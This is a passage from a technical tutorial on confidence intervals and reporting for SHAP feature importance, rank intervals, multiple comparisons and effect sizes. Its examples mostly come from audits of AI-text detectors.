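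The true value of 0.20 is unknown, so Whitehouse and colleagues work with pairs of cases. For a first case $X$ and a second case $X'$ with label $Y'$, they calculate

$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + 2\hat\phi(X)\big\{\psi(X,X') - \hat\phi(X)\big\} + \alpha(X')\big\{Y' - \hat\mu(X')\big\}$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated SHAP value, $\hat\mu$ is the trained model, and $\psi(X,X')$ is the SHAP value with $X'$ as the only background case. Any one $\psi$ is noisy, but its average over background cases is the model's SHAP value, so the second term corrects errors in $\hat\phi$. The third term corrects errors in the model by comparing the model's prediction with a real label. The weight $\alpha$ depends on how often SHAP's artificial mixtures of features resemble $X'$, compared with how often real cases do. The final estimate averages over all pairs of cases, and the fitted quantities come from separate data.

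For mean absolute SHAP, the factor $2\hat\phi$ would become the slope of the absolute value, which jumps at zero from −1 for negative numbers to +1 for positive ones. The correction therefore fails whenever the estimate has the wrong sign, which happens mostly near zero. For example, if the true value is 0.01 and the estimate is −0.02, the corrected figure is $0.02 - (0.01 + 0.02) = -0.01$ instead of 0.01.

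Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta = 100$, a value of 0.05 stays at 0.05, 0.01 becomes 0.0076, and 0.001 becomes 0.0001. As the sample size $n$ grows, $\beta$ has to increase fast enough for the distortion to vanish, but more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. If $\beta$ grows too fast, the function bends so sharply near zero that the problem returns. These conditions only limit how fast $\beta$ grows, so an analyst with 2,000 texts can't use them to choose its value.

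For a useless feature, the estimate and its standard error again both shrink too fast. Setting a minimum for the estimated variance fixes this. With a minimum of 0.01 and 10,000 cases, the interval always extends at least 0.002 on each side of the estimate, so it is wider than necessary for features with a smaller true variance. The paper's formula takes the smaller of the estimated variance and the minimum, but its argument requires the larger.

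The theory requires every mixture of features that SHAP creates to be possible in real data, which excludes some common situations. For example, the method doesn't apply when C always equals A. If two features are very highly correlated but not identical, some of the weights can become enormous. The experiments measure errors in the estimated SHAP values of one feature out of five, but don't test the intervals. With 20,000 cases, the corrected method had an average squared error of 0.141 when it used all the data for both fitting steps, compared with 0.288 for an uncorrected method that split the data between the steps. The intervals have a proof for large samples, but how well they work with a few thousand texts is unknown.

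### Intervals for ranks

A reader who sees only a ranking needs an interval for each rank. The canoe study used the middle 95% of each feature's ranks in bootstrap samples, which is unreliable because resamples tend to repeat chance differences between features in the original sample. If ten features are equally important, the interval for the one that happened to rank first may end well before tenth. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals of this kind did not reliably contain all the true ranks.

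Neuhof and Benjamini's own method starts from a table of every feature's contribution in every case:

1. For each pair of features, test the average paired difference in both directions.
2. Adjust the p-values for the number of tests.
3. Set a feature's best possible rank to one plus the number of features that are significantly more important.
4. Set its worst possible rank to the total number of features minus the number that are significantly less important.

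If the adjusted tests keep the chance of any false result below 10%, all the true ranks lie inside their intervals with probability at least 90%. The analyst can therefore pick any feature after seeing the results, and its interval remains valid.

The table applies this to an XGBoost model that predicts bicycle rentals, using the SHAP values of 50 cases and 90% intervals.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Observed rank | Interval for the rank |
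|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 | 7 |

Two features are significantly more important than working day and two are significantly less important, so its rank is between third and fifth. Temperature and month differ significantly in importance, but working day does not differ significantly from either. In 1,000 other samples of 50 cases, the most common order appeared in 69% and the next most common in 29%.

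The same intervals can be used to identify the top $k$ features. Hour, year, temperature and working day could each be in the top three, because their best possible ranks are third or better. With at least 90% confidence, these four include the true top three. Only hour and year are certain to be in the top three, because their worst possible ranks are also third or better. Exactly five features could be in the top five, so the sample settles which features belong there, though their order is unclear.

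The target was 90%, but in most simulations the intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they are wider than necessary. However, they failed badly in a test with 30 correlated features and a random forest, where a few cases had extremely large SHAP values. Holm and Min-P are two ways of adjusting the p-values.

| Cases explained | All ranks covered, Holm | All ranks covered, Min-P |
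|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 14% |

Coverage fell as the number of cases grew, so a large sample does not guarantee good coverage. The estimate depends on how many rare cases the sample contains, as it does for a phrase that occurs in only 2% of texts, and the standard error looks small when there are few. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a more robust test in this situation, but a test that gives less weight to extreme values no longer compares mean absolute SHAP and may rank a rare but decisive phrase near the bottom.

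The method can also use retrained models instead of cases. Neuhof and Benjamini trained random forests on samples of 3,000 criminal records and compared the rank intervals from 10 models with those from 40. The dataset has only 6,172 records, so the training sets must have overlapped heavily. The paired tests assume that the models are independent, so these intervals are too narrow, for the same reason as the naive interval for 15 refits.

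### Multiple comparisons

If the errors of 14 separate 95% intervals are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value is 51%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by 14. Each interval then extends 2.91 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96, making it about 50% wider.

Intervals need adjusting even if the analyst reports only the top feature, because the largest estimate tends to be too high. With 20 equally important features and independent errors, an ordinary 95% interval around the largest estimate lies entirely above the true value in 40% of samples. A Bonferroni correction for 20 features reduces this to about 2.5% of samples.

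Holm's method improves on Bonferroni for tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value would fall below the one before it, Holm's method raises it to match. Comparing 14 features in both directions takes 182 tests, so the first multiplier is 182. Min-P uses the bootstrap to allow for correlation between the tests, which can produce narrower rank intervals. But Neuhof and Benjamini found it less efficient than Holm for an XGBoost model when there were few cases.

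These methods limit the chance of even one false positive, which suits claims that someone will act on. For a first look at hundreds of features, limiting the expected share of false positives among the features declared important is often enough, according to *xplainfi*. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this. Without adjustment, a detector with 284 irrelevant features would produce about 14 false positives at the 5% level.

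Removing features with no importance before ranking the rest also reduces the number of tests. In one of Neuhof and Benjamini's datasets, 31 of 118 features had an importance of exactly zero and shared the bottom 31 ranks. But if the analyst uses the same cases to choose which features to remove and to run the tests, the adjusted p-values do not account for that choice.

### Software

Most feature importance packages don't provide valid confidence intervals. Among the R packages that the *xplainfi* paper compares, only *xplainfi* and *vimp*, the package from Williamson and colleagues, offer confidence intervals or tests.

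| Package | Language | Target | Intervals and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xplainfi* | R | Fixed model or training procedure | Nadeau–Bengio intervals, LOCO tests, tests of conditional importance |
| *vimp* | R | Population | Williamson and colleagues' intervals and tests |
| *fippy* | Python | Mainly fixed models | Intervals from errors on individual test cases |

Neuhof and Benjamini have published Python code that computes confidence intervals for feature ranks. The code needs only the table of contributions, so an outsider can use it on SHAP values estimated through queries.

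Some reported ranges look like confidence intervals but are not. Software for SAGE, which uses Shapley's formula to divide a model's performance among its features, can report a range based on the variation between random orders of the features. *xplainfi* omits these ranges because their coverage is unclear. For comparison, it offers uncorrected intervals for repeated refits, but warns that they are not valid for inference. Adjusting for multiple comparisons in *xplainfi* changes only the p-values, unless the user chooses Bonferroni, which also adjusts the intervals. With Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg, a feature can therefore have an adjusted p-value above 0.05 even though its unadjusted interval excludes zero.

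## Reporting how much a feature changes a detector's output

An effect size is the amount by which a detector's output or error rate changes when a feature changes, in stated units. A feature's importance doesn't give this amount, even if its confidence interval is narrow. Suppose an auditor reports that word variety has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.10, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.11. A reader still can't tell whether more varied words raise or lower the score, or how many texts would gain or lose a flag. Ewald and colleagues similarly distinguish feature effect methods, which show how predictions change with a feature's value, from feature importance methods, which give each feature one number.

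### What mean absolute SHAP leaves out

Mean absolute SHAP ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the detector's output. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written peer reviews, gives this direction in its explanations of individual reviews.

For some features, no single sign would be right. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example like the following. Suppose a detector gives high scores to both very short and very long texts, and its output is

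$$f = (x_1^2 - 1) + x_2$$

where $x_1$ is text length and $x_2$ is word variety. Both are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The SHAP values are $x_1^2 - 1$ and $x_2$, and their average sizes are 0.97 and 0.80, so length ranks first. But the linear model that best fits the output has a slope of 0 for length and 1 for word variety.

Kim and colleagues' φ-table therefore lists each feature's importance, its slope in a linear model of the output, and a confidence interval for that slope. It also gives the share of the output's variance that the linear model reproduces. Here that share is only a third, so a slope of zero may not mean that length has no effect. Kim and colleagues designed the table for models that predict a number, and its intervals don't account for the features having been chosen on the same data.

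Mean absolute SHAP also mixes how strongly a feature acts with how often it varies. Suppose a phrase occurs in a share $p$ of texts and always adds $\Delta$ to the score. If the background sample has the same share, the phrase's SHAP value is $\Delta(1-p)$ in texts that contain it and $-\Delta p$ in the others. The average size is

$$p\,\Delta(1-p) + (1-p)\,\Delta p = 2\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

A phrase that adds 0.50 to the score in 2% of texts has an importance of 0.0196, and one that adds 0.04 in half of all texts has an importance of 0.0200. Their importances are nearly equal, although the rare phrase has 12.5 times the effect on a text that contains it.

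Changing the background texts changes the comparison again, even if the detector and the explained texts stay the same. If no background text contains either phrase, the importance becomes 0.02 for the common phrase and 0.01 for the rare one, so the common phrase now looks twice as important.

### Log-odds and probabilities

Software often calculates SHAP values in log-odds. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* states that its values are in log-odds, not on the probability scale, and that they do not identify causal effects. If the scale is not stated, many readers will take a value of 0.3 to mean 30 percentage points.

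Adding $\phi$ to the log-odds changes a probability $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\phi}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\phi}}$$

A SHAP value of +1 therefore raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73, a score of 0.95 to 0.98, and a score of 0.05 to 0.13. The increase is 23, 3 or 8 percentage points, depending on what the other features contribute.

A feature's effect on flags also depends on the threshold. If the detector flags texts that score above 0.90, adding 1 to the log-odds changes the outcome only for texts that previously scored between 0.77 and 0.90. A feature with a large importance in log-odds may change very few flags if few texts score in that range.

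A SHAP value also does not measure the effect of raising a feature by one unit, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports finding published applied papers that read it that way. In the earlier logistic regression example, word variety had a weight of 4 and a SHAP value of 0.20 for one text. Raising that text's word variety by 0.01 would add 0.04 to the log-odds, which is the change multiplied by the weight and can't be worked out from the SHAP value alone.

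### Change in score along a feature's range

Someone who can enter feature values directly can measure an effect in units of the score. Partial dependence is the average score when every text gets the same value of one feature and keeps its own values for the rest. The effect of moving feature $j$ from $u$ to $w$ is

$$\text{PD}_j(w) - \text{PD}_j(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(w, x^{(i)}_{-j}) - f(u, x^{(i)}_{-j})\big]$$

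where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ contains the other features of text $i$. Each bracket is one text's change in score, so the interval for a fixed detector is the average change plus or minus about two standard errors. If moving word variety from 0.50 to 0.65 raises the score of 200 independent texts by 0.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.11. The analyst should choose the two values before seeing the results and make sure that both are common in real texts.

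An average can hide large differences between texts. In the detector with the score $0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB$, switching A on raises the average score by 0.40, but it raises the score by 0.20 in texts without B and by 0.60 in texts with B. If a feature raised half of the scores by 0.20 and lowered the other half by 0.20, its partial dependence would be flat. Drawing a separate curve for each text shows these differences.

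Partial dependence also evaluates the detector on combinations of features that may never occur. Suppose half of all texts are long, with word variety between 0.40 and 0.60, and half are short, with word variety between 0.60 and 0.80. The detector adds 0.40 to the score of any long text with word variety above 0.60. No such text exists, but the average score is still 0.20 higher when every text's word variety is set to 0.70 than when it is set to 0.50.

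Accumulated local effects, or ALE, largely avoid this problem by changing each text only a little. The analyst divides the feature's range into bins with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. For the texts in each bin, the analyst calculates how much the score changes between the bin's lower and upper edge, then averages within bins and adds up the averages:

$$\text{ALE}_j(z_K) - \text{ALE}_j(z_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in I_k}\big[f(z_k, x^{(i)}_{-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x^{(i)}_{-j})\big]$$

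Here $I_k$ is the set of texts in bin $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of texts in that bin. In the example, with bin edges at 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, only short texts move above 0.60. The total effect is zero, which matches how the detector treats real texts.

If the texts are independent and the analyst fixed the bins in advance, the standard error of the total effect is $\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2/n_k}$, where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the changes in bin $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of texts in it. With four bins of 50 texts, an average change of 0.02 in each and a standard deviation of 0.06, the total effect is 0.08 and its interval is 0.05 to 0.11. If the analyst chose the bins from the data, a bootstrap that repeats this choice is safer.

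A weakness of ALE is that different texts supply different parts of the curve, so a total of 0.08 doesn't mean that any one text would gain 0.08 by moving across the whole range. The result also depends on bin width, since wide bins bring back unrealistic combinations of feature values and narrow bins contain few texts.

*Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* combines these measures sensibly. It reports bootstrap intervals for mean absolute SHAP and uses partial dependence and ALE to show the direction and approximate size of each effect.

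### Change in flag rate after an edit

An outsider who can submit only whole texts can edit them and count how many the detector flags. This measure works even when the detector returns only a yes or no. It also has a clear interpretation in the sense that Bordt and colleagues ask for, because it answers a question a student or teacher might have.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a detector responds to paragraph breaks. The auditor collects 120 single-paragraph texts, each written by a different person. An editor divides every text into four paragraphs without changing any words, and the auditor submits both versions of each text to the detector.

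| | Flagged after the edit | Not flagged after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the edit | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Not flagged before the edit | 3 | 99 | 102 |
| Total | 9 | 111 | 120 |

The flag rate falls from 15% to 7.5%. Only the texts whose flag changed contribute to the difference. If $L$ texts lose their flag and $G$ gain one, the fall and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{L - G}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{L + G - \frac{(L-G)^2}{n}}$$

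This is the usual standard error of an average, applied to a list with +1 for each text that loses its flag, −1 for each text that gains one and 0 for the rest. With $L = 12$, $G = 3$ and $n = 120$, the fall is 7.5 percentage points and the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{120}\sqrt{15 - \frac{81}{120}} = 0.0315$$

The approximate 95% interval is therefore 1.3 to 13.7 percentage points. Treating the two versions as separate samples of 120 texts would give a wider interval, −0.4 to 15.4, because it ignores that the same texts tend to be flagged both times.

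The simple formula is unreliable when few flags change. If no flags changed, it would give an interval of exactly zero to zero, even though 120 texts cannot rule out a small effect. Tango's score interval for paired proportions is more reliable in such cases. It includes every possible true difference that a test would not reject, recalculating the standard error for each. For the 120 texts, it runs from 1.3 to 14.6 percentage points. If no flags changed, it would run from −3.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

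The main weakness is that an edit may change more than the feature of interest. Dividing a text into paragraphs doesn't change its words, but it changes both the number of paragraphs and their average length, so the test can't show which of these the detector measures. Word variety is harder to edit in isolation, because replacing varied words with repeated ones may also change word length, readability and predictability.

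An auditor can partly deal with this by measuring all known features before and after the edit, and by using a control edit. For word variety, the editor could make a second version that replaces the same number of words but leaves variety unchanged. The auditor then compares the flags of the two edited versions, using the same paired formula. This removes the effect of replacing words in general, but not the effect of any other feature that changes along with variety.

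The result applies to texts like those the auditor edited. If single-paragraph texts make up 30% of human-written submissions, and the auditor's sample represents them well, splitting them into paragraphs would lower the overall flag rate by about 2.3 percentage points. Unlike mean absolute SHAP, this calculation keeps the strength of the effect separate from how common the feature is.

### Loss of accuracy or AUC

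When the question is how much a detector's performance relies on a feature, the natural unit is the loss of accuracy or AUC (also called AUROC) after shuffling the feature. The loss of AUC is

$$\Delta\text{AUC}_j = \text{AUC}\big(f(X)\big) - \text{AUC}\big(f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\big)$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature. A fall from 0.95 to 0.91 means that, in random pairs of one AI-written and one human-written text, the AI-written text gets the higher score 91% of the time instead of 95%.

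To get an interval for the loss, the analyst can repeatedly resample the AI-written and human-written texts separately, keeping each text's original and shuffled scores together, and recalculate the loss each time. *Intracardiac thrombus formations despite continuous oral anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation patients* instead based its intervals for the loss of AUC on repeated permutations, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of patients.

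The paired formula for flags also works for loss of accuracy. $L$ becomes the number of texts that the detector classifies correctly before the shuffle and wrongly after it, and $G$ the number that it classifies wrongly before and correctly after. If the analyst averages over several shuffles, bootstrapping the texts is simpler.

AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a change that lowers every score by 0.20 leaves it the same, even if most flags disappear. Accuracy depends on both the threshold and the mix of human and AI texts, and a drop in accuracy does not show whether the detector missed more AI texts or flagged more human ones. Where false accusations are the concern, the auditor should report the two error rates separately.

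Shuffling also can't show the effect of a feature that hardly varies in the test data. If every test text has one paragraph, shuffling the number of paragraphs changes nothing, but the edit in the previous example still changes 15 flags.

### Writing up the result

Here is a poor report of the paragraph test:

> SHAP analysis showed that paragraph count was the most important feature (p < 0.05). Adding paragraph breaks halves false positives, which proves that the detector is biased against people who write in single paragraphs.

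The p-value comes from the edit, not from the SHAP ranking. The number of flags halved in this sample, but the 95% interval for the relative fall is roughly 9% to 72%. The test also didn't compare groups of writers, so the auditor would have to compare flag rates to find out whether the detector flags people who write in single paragraphs more often than other people.

A better version gives the counts and limits the claim:

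> The detector (October version, threshold 0.5) flagged 18 of 120 human-written, single-paragraph texts. After an editor divided each text into four paragraphs without changing any words, the detector flagged 9. Twelve texts lost their flag and three gained one. The flag rate fell by 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 14.6, Tango's method). The interval includes uncertainty from the choice of texts but not from retraining the detector.

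A reader can recalculate the interval from the counts, but not from the two flag rates alone. The last sentence matters because readers tend to assume that an interval covers every source of error. *Emerging Zoonotic Sporotrichosis in Fortaleza, Brazil* similarly states that the intervals for its performance measures don't capture the full variability of model development, because the study resampled whole neighbourhoods or other groups without refitting its models.

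### What to include

The table lists what a reader needs to judge a claim about a feature. The entries continue the invented paragraph test and add the SHAP analysis that led to it, which used 200 other texts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | One fixed detector, October version, threshold 0.5 |
| Data and sample sizes | 200 texts explained; 120 different texts edited; one text per author |
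| Background | 100 other texts drawn at random from the same source |
| Output scale | Log-odds for SHAP values; percentage points for flags |
| Seeds and refits | 10 explainer seeds; no refits, because the training data are private |
| Correlated groups | Paragraph count and average paragraph length reported together |
| Estimate with interval | Flag rate fell by 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 14.6) |
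| Rank range | The paragraph group could rank anywhere from first to third |
| Confirming test | Paragraph edit, chosen before the auditor collected the 120 texts |

Most of these details take only a few words to report. *A transparent 13-gene transcriptomic candidate signature for cervical neoplastic spectrum* states in one sentence that it computed SHAP values for 60 samples, chosen with a fixed seed, against a background of 20, so readers can see that the values are based on little data.

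The row on correlated groups helps prevent a common overstatement, which is to present the order of correlated features as stable. Caraker and colleagues checked four pairs of tumour measurements whose order published studies had presented as stable, and found flip rates between 28% and 48% across 50 models. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends grouping highly correlated features before the analysis and using bootstrap intervals for individual patients' SHAP values.

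*Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents a longer checklist of ten items as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Besides the output scale, the background and the seeds, the checklist includes the value function, at least one measure of stability, and the known ways the method can fail in that setting. It also covers whether the published numbers are signed, absolute or rescaled, which is easy to forget when copying values from a plot.

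A completed checklist can still mislead. In the paper's example, TreeSHAP explains a credit-risk model using 1,000 reference records, and the entry for uncertainty is "exact computation; no sampling error". The values are exact for those 1,000 records, but another 1,000 would give slightly different values, and a retrained model might give very different ones. The checklist also requires at least one measure of faithfulness, such as the fall in accuracy after removing the top-ranked features and retraining the model, but this evaluates the attributions as a whole. A reader may still not know how much one feature changes the score or the flag rate.

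General guidelines for error bars also apply here. Under the NeurIPS conference's checklist, reproduced in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), authors should state what varies between the results, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For example, if a detector flags 1 of 120 texts, the simple 95% interval for the flag rate runs from −0.8% to 2.5%.

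### Planned and exploratory analyses

The result of the paragraph test means more if the auditor planned the test beforehand. An exact test comparing the 12 lost flags with the 3 gained gives a p-value of 0.035. If the auditor had tried 14 different edits and reported the one with the lowest p-value, the Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.035 by 14, giving 0.49, which is no evidence of an effect.

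A planned analysis fixes the feature, edit, threshold, outcome and sample size before anyone sees the results. The accelerometry study, for instance, finalised its analysis plan before fitting any models. Planning also lets researchers calculate how many texts to test. If 12.5% of flags change, as they did here, an interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points requires about 510 texts.

Everything else is exploratory and should be labelled that way. *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value* labels its SHAP results exploratory because it computed them on models trained on the full dataset. The study also refitted the model on 500 bootstrap samples and recorded how often each feature reached the top three and top five. Those refits help show whether the ranking is stable, but they can't confirm the ranking because they reuse the same patients.

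Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that researchers should use SHAP to propose hypotheses about the data, not to validate them. They trained models on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each and compared the explanations with the process that generated the data. The explanations were often right on average about the direction and relative importance of features, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors.

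Agreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a useful sign that the explanations matched the data, especially for importance rankings. But Wang and colleagues defined the correct ranking by mean absolute SHAP values computed from the true process. A ranking could therefore match it perfectly without showing the direction of an effect or its size in practical units.

### What published studies report

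Published studies rarely report how uncertain their SHAP results are. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, examined 33 biomedical papers from a single week in April 2024 that used SHAP with machine learning. Only one applied statistics to the SHAP values, and it did so to summarise them rather than to check them. About 82% omitted the dependence plot, which shows how a feature's SHAP values change with the feature's value. One week is a small sample, and practice may have changed since.

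*Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies that predict breast cancer subtypes and found that few reported uncertainty even for their predictions. Only one tested its complete model on a separate group of patients. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* found only five studies that formally evaluated their explanations, three of which measured stability across folds of the data.

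Plots of effects are also uncommon. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* found that 63 of 76 publications used SHAP and eight used partial dependence. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* counted 61 studies with some form of explanation. Of these, 45 gave importance rankings and one gave a partial dependence plot.

Wang and colleagues also reviewed how 181 business papers interpreted SHAP or LIME. Almost all (97.8%) drew conclusions about the strength of features, and 75.4% about their direction. Of the 181 papers, 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data and not just the model. That share was 16% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. Peer review at leading journals may catch some of these claims, or those journals may attract more careful authors.

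These reviews cover medicine and business, so they don't show how often studies of AI-text or phishing detectors report uncertainty.
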